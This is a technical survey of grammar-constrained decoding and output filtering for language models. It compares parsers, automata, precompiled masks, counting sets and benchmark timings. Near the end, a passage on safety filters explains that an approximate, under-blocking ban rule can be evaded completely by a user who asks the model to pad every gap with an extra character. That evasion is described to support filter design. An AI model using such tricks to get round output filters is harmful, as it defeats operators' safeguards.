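Most grammar engines, like LLGuidance, divide the work between a lexer and a parser. The lexer passes units called terminals to the parser. Each kind of terminal, such as a number or a name, has its own regular expression, and only the parser needs a stack.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* uses a small grammar for sums as its example:

$$E \to A \mid A + E, \qquad A \to \mathrm{N} \mid (E),$$

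where N is the terminal for a number. The lexer turns `12+3` into N + N. It always takes the longest match, so `12` is one number rather than two, and it can't be sure that a number has ended until it sees the next character. After `1`, the token `+` completes the number and starts a plus sign, so the parser has to check the sequence N +, which is legal. The token `)` leads to N ), which is illegal because no bracket is open. After `(1`, the lexer is in the same state as before, but now `)` is legal because the parser's stack holds an open bracket.

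When a filter is split into a lexer and a parser, the state blow-up occurs mainly in the lexer. If a JSON schema requires a text field to match `.*x.{30}`, a fully compiled lexer needs 2³¹ states for that field, while the parser reads the whole field as one terminal. Nesting lengthens the parser's stack but adds no states. An engine can avoid the blow-up by building the lexer's states only as they are needed, as LLGuidance does.

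The parser can also grow exponentially. Each state of an LR parser, the usual deterministic type, is a set of positions in the grammar's rules. The parser generator finds these sets by a subset construction, and some artificial grammars produce exponentially many. But programming language designers usually want their languages to be easy to parse. According to *GRID*, the grammars of three widely used database systems, PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, are in LALR(1), a class that has compact parser tables.

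A separate lexer introduces some errors. In Java, `List<List<T>>` ends with two closing brackets, but a lexer that takes the longest match reads `>>` as one operator. The machine-checked proof assumes that whitespace can appear between any two terminals without changing the meaning, which may not hold in Python and YAML, where indentation matters. While writing the proof, the researchers also found that the published method could allow the stop token in the middle of an unfinished terminal. They fixed this error and proved the corrected version.

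### Sorting tokens before generation

Even when the parser is deterministic, the engine can't store a mask for every stack, because there are infinitely many. XGrammar, from 2024, stores what it can decide without the stack. Li and colleagues, who developed its successor XGrammar-2, describe how it classifies each token, at each position in the grammar, as always legal, never legal or context-dependent. In the middle of a JSON number, for example, `2` is always legal and `x` never is. The token `2]` is legal only if the number is directly inside an array, so XGrammar checks it against the stack during generation. XGrammar also uses the rules that refer to the current one to rule out some tokens in advance. It can reject `2:`, for example, because a comma, a closing bracket or white space can follow a number, but a colon cannot.

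The group of context-dependent tokens can still be large. *GRID* proves that an engine can't decide these tokens correctly if it stores verdicts only by lexer state and legal next terminals, because the validity of a token that finishes one terminal and begins another depends on the stack after the first. It instead groups tokens that will always receive the same verdict and checks each group once. On its SQL test, this reduced the checks per step from about 25,000 to about 150. The median mask took 3.6 to 6.7 microseconds, depending on the tokenizer. The developer, who works for the company evolutionID, ran these tests himself, and LLGuidance was still more consistent on the slowest 1% of masks.

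Preparing such tables for full programming languages used to take a long time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that existing methods needed either more than 30 minutes of preparation or more than a second per token. One of these methods, SynCode, prepares a table for every sequence of terminals up to a fixed length. A grammar with 99 terminals has 9,801 possible pairs and 970,299 possible triples, most of which never occur within a single token.

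GreatGramma, the engine of Park and colleagues, checks only terminal sequences that some token can produce. For each lexer state, it runs every token and records the terminals that the token completes, plus one that could come next. It then inverts this table to map each sequence to the tokens that produce it. During generation, the parser tests each context-dependent sequence once, and the engine allows the tokens listed for the sequences that pass. The machine-checked proof is about this method.

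*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* compares three engines on simplified grammars of Go, Java and Python, using five hand-written programs for each. The table gives the results for Python.

| Vocabulary | Preparation, Outlines | Preparation, SynCode | Preparation, GreatGramma | Per token, Outlines | Per token, SynCode | Per token, GreatGramma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 5 s | 768 s | 35 s | 3.2 s | 62 ms | 7 ms |
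| 128,000 | 5 s | 2,789 s | 171 s | 13.2 s | 71 ms | 30 ms |
| 152,000 | 5 s | 3,268 s | 155 s | 15.1 s | 71 ms | 32 ms |

GreatGramma's preparation was about 18 times faster than SynCode's on average across all three languages. Outlines needed little preparation because its grammar module tests each token during generation, which took seconds. The version of XGrammar available then failed on all three grammars. GreatGramma still exceeded the budget of 10 milliseconds per token with the two larger vocabularies.

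### Deterministic parsers

An engine can precompute more if the parser is deterministic. An LR(1) parser reads from left to right, and its stack and the next terminal determine each action. It either shifts, which pushes the terminal onto the stack, or reduces, which replaces the symbols of a finished rule on top of the stack with the rule's name.

One terminal can trigger several reductions. After `(1+2`, the stack for the sum grammar contains `(`, `A`, `+` and `N`. If the next terminal is `)`, the parser reduces `N` to `A`, `A` to `E`, and `A + E` to `E` before it can shift the bracket. After `(2`, it needs only the first two reductions. The Pre³ system (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) computes these chains in advance and stores each as a single transition with a condition on the top of the stack. Exactly one transition then applies, so the engine never has to explore alternatives.

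A sum can have any number of terms, so the chains can be arbitrarily long, and storing them all would take infinitely many transitions. Pre³ finds the parser loops that produce these chains and removes the repeated entries from the stack whenever the text completes a loop. This is harmless for a sum, because the number of earlier terms doesn't affect what may follow, but it would be an error for nested brackets, because every open bracket must still be closed.

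Preparation takes three to five seconds for complex JSON grammars and less than 0.1 seconds for arithmetic. With Llama-3-8B and 512 simultaneous replies, a decoding step took 92 milliseconds without a filter, 148 with XGrammar and 104 with Pre³. Pre³'s advantage over XGrammar ranged from almost nothing to 41%, depending on the model and the batch size.

LR(1) grammars describe exactly the languages that deterministic pushdown automata recognise, so some context-free languages, such as the even-length palindromes, have no LR(1) grammar. Chen and colleagues' claim that nearly all context-free grammars can be converted to LR(1) form is therefore too strong, and is reasonable only for the data formats and programming languages that developers usually want.

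### Classifying the parser's stack

In August 2026, Li, Dong and colleagues, a group led from Peking University, showed how to remove the remaining checks against the parser. Their paper, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, proves that, for a deterministic grammar and any given token, the set of combinations of lexer state and parser stack that permit the token is a regular language. A finite automaton can therefore read the stack as input and select the right mask at the end.

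In the bracket grammar, `]` is legal if `]` is on top of the stack, and `])` is legal if the top two symbols are `]` and `)`. If no token contains more than *c* closing brackets, the mask depends only on the top *c* symbols, so there are at most $2^{c+1} - 1$ different masks, however deeply the brackets are nested.

For grammars in general, the proof relies on each parser move changing only the top of the stack, so a finite-state transducer can read the old stack from the top and write the new one. The method builds one transducer for moves that read nothing and one for each terminal, then chains them together for every sequence of terminals that a token can produce. Discarding the output of a chained transducer leaves a finite automaton that accepts exactly the stacks from which the parser can read that sequence. The program then joins the automata for all tokens and lexer states into one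 and makes it deterministic. This step again uses the subset construction, with its exponential worst case, but on an automaton that reads stacks rather than the model's output.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 programs in each of three languages and on 1,000 JSON schemas, using one processor thread. The table shows their results for the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3. The last column is the decoding time after which the new method, including its preparation, has taken less total time than LLGuidance.

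| Grammar | Mask, stack classification | Mask, LLGuidance | Mask, GreatGramma | Preparation | Memory for preparation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas | 2.3 µs | 73 µs | 8,556 µs | 28 s | 3 GiB | 25 s |
| Java | 2.4 µs | 1,352 µs | 21,403 µs | 467 s | 41 GiB | 147 s |
| Go | 2.5 µs | failed | 27,221 µs | 1,172 s | 88 GiB | – |
| SQL | 2.6 µs | 826 µs | 20,955 µs | 4,663 s | 255 GiB | 2,826 s |

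The mask times hardly change with the grammar or the vocabulary, because the engine reads the stack once and looks up a stored mask. The heavy computation happens during preparation instead. For SQL, the finished automaton and its masks occupy more than 6 GiB of memory during generation, compared with about 2 MiB for a typical JSON schema.

The break-even times are short because they are calculated for a busy server. For a JSON schema, each mask saves about 70 microseconds, so it takes about 400,000 tokens to recover 28 seconds of preparation. A server must generate 16,000 tokens per second to produce that many in 25 seconds, which is plausible for many simultaneous replies from the one-billion-parameter model in this comparison. A single user with a new schema would wait 28 seconds for the first token and never recover the time. Li and colleagues generally recommend that users prepare new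 JSON schemas themselves, but this makes sense only for large jobs that use the same schema throughout. For programming languages, they suggest that model developers prepare the files once and publish them. The compressed files are small, at 59 MiB for SQL.

The method correctly accepted or rejected between 99.6% and 100% of the test samples. The errors all came from the lexer, which the method takes from GreatGramma. For example, some tokenizers split one Unicode character across several tokens, which the lexer doesn't account for.

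### Earley parsing

Jay Earley's parsing method, published in 1970, works for every context-free grammar, including those with no deterministic automaton. It tracks all possible partial parses together, much as an NFA simulation tracks all active states. After each character, the parser has a set of items of the form

$$[A \to \alpha \bullet \beta,\; o].$$

Such an item means that the parser began to match the rule $A \to \alpha\beta$ at position *o*, has matched $\alpha$, and still needs $\beta$. Three operations produce new items:

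- If an item needs a nonterminal next, *predict* adds that nonterminal's rules at the current position.
- If an item needs the character that comes next, *scan* moves its dot past the character.
- If an item is finished, *complete* goes back to the position where it began and advances every item that was waiting for it there.

With the palindrome grammar, the set after the text `aa` contains $[S \to aSa\,\bullet,\, 0]$, so the text is complete. It also contains $[S \to aS \bullet a,\, 1]$, in which the second `a` begins an inner palindrome, as it would in `aaaa`. Because the parser keeps both possibilities, it doesn't need to choose a midpoint.

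The number of items after *t* characters is at most proportional to *t* times the size of the grammar, so it doesn't grow exponentially. But the work per character can increase with the length of the text, and it depends on how the developer writes the grammar. *Attention Meets Reachability* compares two grammars that both permit every text of `a`s and `b`s. With the rules $S \to aS \mid bS \mid \varepsilon$, an engine can do a constant amount of work per character. With the rule $S \to SS$, rules for single letters, and a separate rule for the empty text, a text of *n* letters has exponentially many parses. Any engine that keeps a compact record of all of them needs work proportional to $t^2$ at the *t*th character. A filter needs only a yes-or-no answer, so this bound doesn't apply to every masking engine, but it shows why an engine's speed can differ greatly between two grammars that give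 identical masks.

XGrammar-2, which appeared in January 2026, combines Earley parsing with stored masks. Its developers replaced the pushdown automaton because the number of states can grow exponentially for nondeterministic grammars. Like XGrammar, XGrammar-2 stores token groups, but only for items whose next symbol is a character. It checks the context-dependent tokens against the full set of items.

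Li and colleagues also measured how much the engine can reuse when every request brings different tools. Each of 100 requests offered 500 tools drawn at random from 1,908. No complete grammar occurred twice, but about 96% of the parts did. The engine can also switch grammars within a reply. While the model writes ordinary text, an Aho–Corasick automaton scans for tags, such as the one that opens a tool call. When that tag appears, the engine applies the tool's schema until the call ends. With 100 tags, this method took 2 seconds to compile, compared with 15.5 seconds for an ordinary grammar that described the same behaviour.

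Li and colleagues measured each technique's effect by adding the techniques one at a time and testing the engine on JSONSchemaBench schemas.

| Engine | Preparation | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Earley parser with all masks in advance | 4,960 ms | 46 µs |
| and masks computed when first needed | 612 ms | 722 µs |
| and masks shared between grammars | 535 ms | 334 µs |
| and compressed counters | 5.4 ms | 126 µs |

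Most of the last improvement comes from a few schemas with large counters, which the engine stores as numbers instead of expanding. Computing masks lazily shortens preparation but makes each mask slower to compute, and the other two techniques recover much of the lost speed. In tests of tool calling on small and medium-sized models, replies with XGrammar-2 took at most 6% longer than replies without a filter.

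In the stack classification paper's tests, XGrammar took 26 milliseconds per mask on JSON schemas, about 200 times the 126 microseconds that XGrammar-2's developers measured on a related collection. The slower tests used XGrammar's latest version, which also had an Earley parser. Much of the gap may be due to the form of the grammars, which the testers generated for a parser with a separate lexer, while XGrammar reads single characters.

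### Grammars that change during generation

Sometimes a grammar's rules aren't complete when generation begins. If a model declares a variable called `total` in a program, that name becomes legal in later expressions. An engine can add a rule for it, but the new rule may also allow new ways of parsing the text already written. The simple solution is to rebuild the parser and reread the whole text after every change.

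GramDelta (Hua et al., November 2026) updates the existing Earley sets instead of rebuilding them. For each nonterminal, it records the positions where an item was waiting for it. When a new rule for that nonterminal arrives, GramDelta adds the rule at those positions, then applies predict, scan and complete only where the additions can produce new items. Hua and colleagues prove that the result is identical to that of a full rebuild, using the fact that an added rule can create new items but never invalidates an old one.

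They tested it on tool-calling tasks with 8,000 tokens of existing text and 32 rule changes, using four models. The median time from a change to the next mask was:

| Method | Time per change |
|---|---|
| GramDelta | 3.7–3.8 ms |
| Full rebuild in the same engine | 41–43 ms |
| LLGuidance | 49–53 ms |
| XGrammar | 501–562 ms |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because it differs from the first only in how the engine handles the change. With the model Qwen3-8B, the average time per output token was 19.6 milliseconds without a filter, 21.2 with GramDelta and 27.1 with LLGuidance. For grammars that changed rarely or not at all, LLGuidance and a precompiled XGrammar added less delay than GramDelta.

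The benefit shrinks when a new rule affects much of the earlier text. In a separate test, GramDelta was 21 times as fast as a rebuild when the change affected none of the stored positions, but only 1.8 times as fast when it affected all of them. GramDelta also can't delete rules. To make a variable's name illegal again when the variable goes out of scope, the engine would have to find and remove every item that depended on that name. GramDelta doesn't record those dependencies, so a filter that needs deletions still has to rebuild its parser.

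## Ways to keep a filter small, approximate it or split it

If a rule's DFA would exceed the state limit, a developer can often still enforce the rule exactly using something other than a single DFA. If not, they can enforce a simpler rule, or check part of the original rule after the model has written the text.

### Separate automata

A joint DFA for ten rules of the form `rdpdr.*cliprdr.*rdpsnd`, each with its own words, needs at least 59,049 states. Ten separate DFAs need only 180 live states in total, one for each letter, if each rule's words are as long as these. At 16,000 bytes per mask, splitting the DFA reduces the stored masks from more than 900 MB to about 3 MB. But the engine then has to update ten automata after every token and combine their masks, allowing only the tokens that all ten allow.

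The combined mask is exact for ban rules, but if one of the rules is a format rule, the mask may permit a token that leads to a dead end, as with `x12` earlier. A developer can also merge only the rules whose joint DFA stays small, as Yu and colleagues did for network rules.

Even a single exact-gap rule can be split. Assigning the characters of the text in turn to *k* + 1 groups puts any two characters that are *k* + 1 places apart next to each other in the same group. Within each group, the rule only forbids an `x` directly followed by a `y`. The automaton for one group tracks whether the group's latest character was an `x` and how many places away its next character is, which takes at most 2(*k* + 1) live states. For *k* = 20, that makes 21 automata with 42 states each, or 882 states instead of 2,097,152. The automata differ only in their starting state, so they can share one table of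 42 masks, which takes less than 1 MB. The engine combines 21 of these masks at each step.

### Dominated states

In a ban rule, NFA state A dominates state B if every ending that completes a forbidden match from B also completes one from A. When both are active, the engine can drop B without changing what the filter blocks.

Under the rule that forbids gaps of at most two characters, for example, the active states after `xax` are 0, 1 and 3. State 1 comes from the newer `x` and dominates state 3, so the engine keeps only {0, 1}. If the subset construction includes this step, the compiler never creates the redundant sets that minimization would otherwise have to merge.

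A compiler can find many dominated states in polynomial time. It starts by assuming that every state dominates every other. It then drops the assumption that state p dominates state q if q has completed a match and p hasn't, or if some character leads from q to a state that none of p's next states on that character dominates. It repeats this until nothing changes. The method misses some dominated states, since finding all of them is PSPACE-complete.

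Engines based on derivatives can do the same with rewriting rules. SRM, the library that .NET's engine grew from, replaces `R{0,m}|R{0,n}` with a single repetition that has the larger limit. For example, after `xx`, the running attempts `.{0,1}y` and `.{0,2}y` become `.{0,2}y`. Moseley and colleagues could not keep this rule because .NET must report the same match end as a backtracking engine. On the text `aa`, `a{0,1}|a{0,2}` stops after one letter and `a{0,2}` after two. A ban filter only has to detect whether a match exists, so it can use the rule.

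### Counters instead of copies

In an exact gap no attempt dominates another, but the compiler can still avoid making *k* copies of a state by keeping one state for the whole gap and attaching a counter to it. Because several attempts may be running at once, the engine needs a set of counter values, called a counting set.

Reading a character adds one to every value. To avoid changing them all, the engine stores a running total of characters read and the total at which each attempt began. With *k* = 3, the total after `xxax` is 4 and the attempts began at 1, 2 and 4, so 3, 2 and 0 characters have followed the three `x`s. A `y` is now illegal because the oldest attempt has reached 3. If any other character comes, the total rises to 5 and the engine removes the oldest attempt from the end of the list. Each step takes constant time, regardless of *k*.

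A programmer could write this by hand for the exact-gap rule, using a ring of *k* + 1 bits. Counting sets let a compiler do it automatically for repeated parts of more than one character. *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction (Technical Report)* (2019) includes a version for repetitions of a single character, such as a gap, but its automata can still grow with the bound. A later method made the automaton's size independent of the bound. It could handle `(ab){5}`, but not `.*(ab){5}`, where the repetition may start anywhere.

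Holík, Síč and colleagues extended that method in *Fast Matching of Regular Patterns with Synchronizing Counting (Technical Report)* (2023). They prove that matching time doesn't depend on the bound if the repetition is synchronizing, which means that a text made of *n* copies of the repeated part never begins with a text made of *n* + 1 copies. Every gap `.{k}` is synchronizing because each copy is exactly one character, but `(a|aa){5}` isn't, because `aa` may be one copy or two. In a large collection of patterns from various sources, 99.6% of the non-trivial repetitions without nesting were synchronizing. The guarantee doesn't cover nested repetitions such as `((a{1000}){1000}){1000}`.

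Outside this class, the engine may have to copy a whole set whenever the automaton branches. In *Efficient Regex Matching with Sparse Counting-Sets*, Berglund, van der Merwe and Sung (2026) reduce the work of copying by storing only the values needed for matching. Suppose a rule forbids gaps of 85 to 100 characters. If three attempts began within 16 characters of one another, the engine can discard the middle one, because whenever its count is in the forbidden range, the count of the oldest or the newest is too. This leaves at most 12 of 101 possible values. If the rule forbids only one exact gap length, no value can be discarded this way.

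Counting sets suit release filters best. A masking filter can't use one stored mask per state, because the mask also depends on the set's contents. Instead, it has to walk the token trie and restore the set whenever it backs up.

### Running the NFA on a GPU

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* describes a masking method that uses an NFA without making it deterministic. It groups all tokens that lead from one state to another into a single edge, then stores three tables of zeros and ones that record the state each edge leaves, the state it enters and the tokens it carries. Multiplying these tables by the list of active states, which GPUs can do very efficiently, gives the states that each token would lead to, for all tokens at once.

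The method also works backwards from the accepting states to find which states can still finish in the remaining number of tokens. Let $\alpha_t(s,v)$ be 1 if token $v$ can lead to state $s$ at step $t$, and let $\beta_t(s)$ be 1 if $s$ can still finish in time. The mask allows $v$ exactly when

$$\sum_s \alpha_t(s,v)\,\beta_t(s) > 0.$$

Suppose the output must match `(ab)+c`, each letter is a token, and the limit is four tokens. After `ab`, an ordinary mask allows both `a` and `c`. A mask that accounts for the limit blocks `a`, because the shortest ending would then be `abc`, which takes three tokens, and only two remain.

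With Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the time per token from 1.69 to 1.86 milliseconds, while ordinary masking took 1.83. All function calls generated with the method were valid within 128 tokens, compared with about 95% under ordinary masking in the JSON tests.

For the SQL rules in the same paper, the character-level NFA had 7,999 states and the DFA had 57,263. Over tokens, the NFA had 31,858 states, and the program ran out of memory while building the DFA. The memory was probably filled by transitions rather than states. Cognetta and Okazaki proved that the token version of a minimal DFA never needs more states than the original, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 57,263 states can have more than seven billion transitions.

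This method helps with format rules such as the schema that requires one of several pairs of keys, where the NFA grows linearly. It doesn't help with the exact-gap ban, because even an NFA for the allowed texts is exponentially large.

In a bachelor's thesis, *NFA vs DFA Representations for the Regular Constraint in Lazy Clause Generation*, Mackay (2026) found a similar pattern in software for puzzles and timetables. The NFA and DFA were about equally fast when the DFA was little larger, but the NFA was about 22 times faster where the growth in size was greatest.

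### Diffusion models

At each step, a diffusion language model predicts all the missing tokens, rather than writing from left to right. It predicts each token separately, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the others again. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of an output that must be a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are legal, so either character can be a decimal point, but a model that predicts the characters separately may write two decimal points.

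Their method samples from the model's predictions restricted to legal texts. For each position $i$ and DFA state $s$, it computes the total probability of all endings that lead to acceptance:

$$\beta_i(s) = \sum_v p_{i+1}(v)\,\beta_{i+1}(\delta(s,v)).$$

At the last position, $\beta$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. The program then draws the tokens in order, multiplying each token's probability by the $\beta$ of the state it leads to. If `1` and the full stop are equally likely at both positions, the program produces each of the three legal texts, `1.`, `.1` and `11`, a third of the time.

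On Dream-7B, drawing the tokens one after another more than doubled the time per reply. Dang and Ermon therefore compute transitions over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more positions, draw the automaton's state in the middle of the text, and then fill in the two halves in parallel. This version added only 4% to the time. With random sampling, accuracy on one set of function calls rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. But the work in the faster version grows with the cube of the number of states, so exponential growth in the DFA would add even more work here than in an ordinary filter.

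The filter for SQL is an NFA with about 10,000 states. Every output is still legal, but the probabilities are no longer exact because the sum counts paths through the NFA rather than texts. Suppose the NFA for two-character numbers has one branch that requires a digit in the first place and another that requires one in the second. The text `11` matches both branches, so it is counted twice and comes out half the time instead of a third.

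### Weighting tokens by their prospects

The same problem affects methods that correct the bias of ordinary masking. In the earlier example with `ac` and `bc`, a mask lets the model start with `a` 60% of the time, although the model would rarely have written `c` after `a`. To get the right proportions, the sampler has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would satisfy the rule after writing that token.

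Computing that chance exactly would mean summing over all possible continuations. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, a system that estimates the chance with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator in which each token depends only on a hidden state. Zhang, Kung and colleagues trained one with 32,768 hidden states on four million samples from GPT-2 Large. Ctrl-G then runs much the same backward sum as above for every pair of hidden state and DFA state. A token that makes success impossible gets a weight of zero, so the outputs always satisfy the rule even though the estimates are imperfect.

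Ctrl-G relies on the fact that, in a DFA, the text so far determines the state and each accepted text has exactly one path. With an ordinary NFA, a token could get too much weight because its continuations have many accepting paths.

An automaton doesn't have to be deterministic to give the right total, as long as each text it accepts has only one accepting path. The NFA for `.*x.{30}` meets this condition with 32 states, because its only accepting path for a text starts counting at the 31st character from the end. Adding up the probabilities from all its active states would give the right total without the DFA's 2³¹ states, though Ctrl-G's published algorithm doesn't accept NFAs.

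Zhang and colleagues intersect the DFAs for separate rules, for example to require two phrases and a length of 25 to 30 words. Running the DFAs separately would not work, because the chance of satisfying two rules is generally not the product of the separate chances. Computing time is proportional to the number of transitions in the combined DFA and to the square of the number of hidden states.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* presents a method that accepts NFAs and corrects the weights afterwards. The method generates several candidate outputs in parallel, compares how likely each was under the skewed weights and under the language model, and copies or discards candidates accordingly. With hidden Markov models of 1,024 to 16,384 states, generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without a filter.

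### Approximating the rule

If no exact form fits the budget, the developer can change the rule. The table shows two substitutes for the exact-gap ban with *k* = 20.

| Forbidden pattern | Live states | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `x.{20}y` | 2,097,152 | none |
| `x.{0,20}y` | 22 | also blocks shorter gaps |
| `x[^x]{20}y` | 22 | misses matches with another `x` in the gap |

The at-most version never lets a forbidden match through, but it also blocks harmless words such as `exactly`, `galaxy` and `oxygen`. If one character in 500 is an `x` and the characters are independent, the original rule blocks 0.2% of all `y`s and the at-most version blocks about 4%.

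The version that matches only gaps without an `x` under-blocks. It misses about 4% of forbidden matches on the same random text, but a user who knows the weakness can ask the model to put an `x` in every gap, and the filter then misses every match.

A safety filter should therefore over-block if a single miss could do serious harm. When violations are rare, however, it can block far more acceptable replies than bad ones. Suppose one reply in 10,000 breaks the original rule and the broader rule also blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million replies, the filter blocks 100 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. A release filter withholds those 10,000 replies. A masking filter makes the model choose other words instead. This may only make the text slightly awkward, but in code or a chemical name it may make the answer wrong. For a mild rule, such as one on house style, a few misses may be preferable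 to over-blocking.

An over-blocking rule can also speed up an exact filter. Any token that the at-most rule allows is also legal under the exact rule, so the engine can copy the at-most rule's stored mask and check only the tokens it blocks. This check uses 21 bits to record where the recent `x`s were. Almost no tokens need it if no `x` has occurred recently.

For format rules, the safe approximation is one that allows fewer texts. For example, requiring the keys of a JSON object to appear in one order excludes many valid objects but never admits an invalid one. Dang and Ermon's filter for 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles instead admits some invalid solutions. Their DFA enforces the shape of the grid and the given digits, but not the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would need an exponentially larger DFA. Without random sampling, Dream-7B solved 92.4% of the puzzles with this filter and 36.4%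 with no filter. A simple check afterwards can catch the wrong solutions.

### Masking one part and checking the rest

Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs) split the work in this way. The company's API doesn't support limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. If a schema requires a number of at least 100, most of the SDK helpers send it as a plain integer and add the minimum to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some helpers then check the reply against the original schema. In TypeScript, the helper for Zod schemas does this check, but the one for raw JSON schemas doesn't, so the limit becomes only a request to the model.

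The mask can also be looser than the schema. Anthropic warns that a reply may contain a permitted value with different capitalization, and that refusals and replies cut off at the token limit may not match the schema.

Checking a reply after it is finished works well if the model usually complies. If 5% of replies fail and the program retries until one passes, it needs about 1.05 attempts on average, but if 90% fail it needs ten, and each attempt generates a full reply. One advantage of retrying over a mask is that it leaves the relative probabilities of the legal replies unchanged.

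Streaming removes much of the benefit, because the user may have read the text, or another program may have acted on it, before the check fails. Even a filter like Frost's, which checks each chunk before release, can let the beginning of a match through.

To hide the whole match, the filter must hold back everything from the first `x` that could still begin one. With *k* = 20, that is at most 21 characters, or about five tokens, which takes a tenth of a second at 20 milliseconds per token. For a rule such as `AB.*CD`, the gap between `AB` and `CD` can be any length, so once `AB` appears, the filter must hold back the rest of the reply until it ends. To enforce a numerical limit in a JSON reply, the filter only has to hold back the number.

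### When a filter exceeds its budget

A filter can keep enforcing a rule after it reaches its state limit. When .NET's engine has created 10,000 states, its default limit, it switches to NFA mode. Moseley and colleagues explain that it then splits the current state into its alternatives and caches transitions for each alternative instead of each combination. Matching becomes slower but stays exact. The exact-gap rule with *k* = 20 has at most 22 alternatives at a time.

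If masks take too long, the server can hold the text back and use a release filter, which needs much less computation. If that is also too slow, the server can use an over-blocking substitute that still keeps forbidden text from the user, provided the operator has prepared and tested it beforehand. Without such a substitute, the server should refuse the request or end the reply with an error rather than silently drop a safety rule. For a format rule, the server can also let the model write without a mask and validate the result, as long as the calling program is designed to handle a failed reply.

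All these methods preserve or approximate a pattern, and the pattern may poorly describe what the operator wants to stop. If the pattern matches 60% of harmful replies and an approximate filter catches 99% of those, switching to an exact filter raises the share of harmful replies caught from 59.4% to 60%. To measure how many harmful replies the pattern covers, the operator has to test the filter on replies that people have judged harmful or harmless, including paraphrases and deliberate attempts at evasion.

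Format rules have the same limitation. In Dang and Ermon's SQL test, the filter raised the share of Dream-7B's queries that followed the rules from 72.2% to 100%, but the share that returned the right answer rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%.
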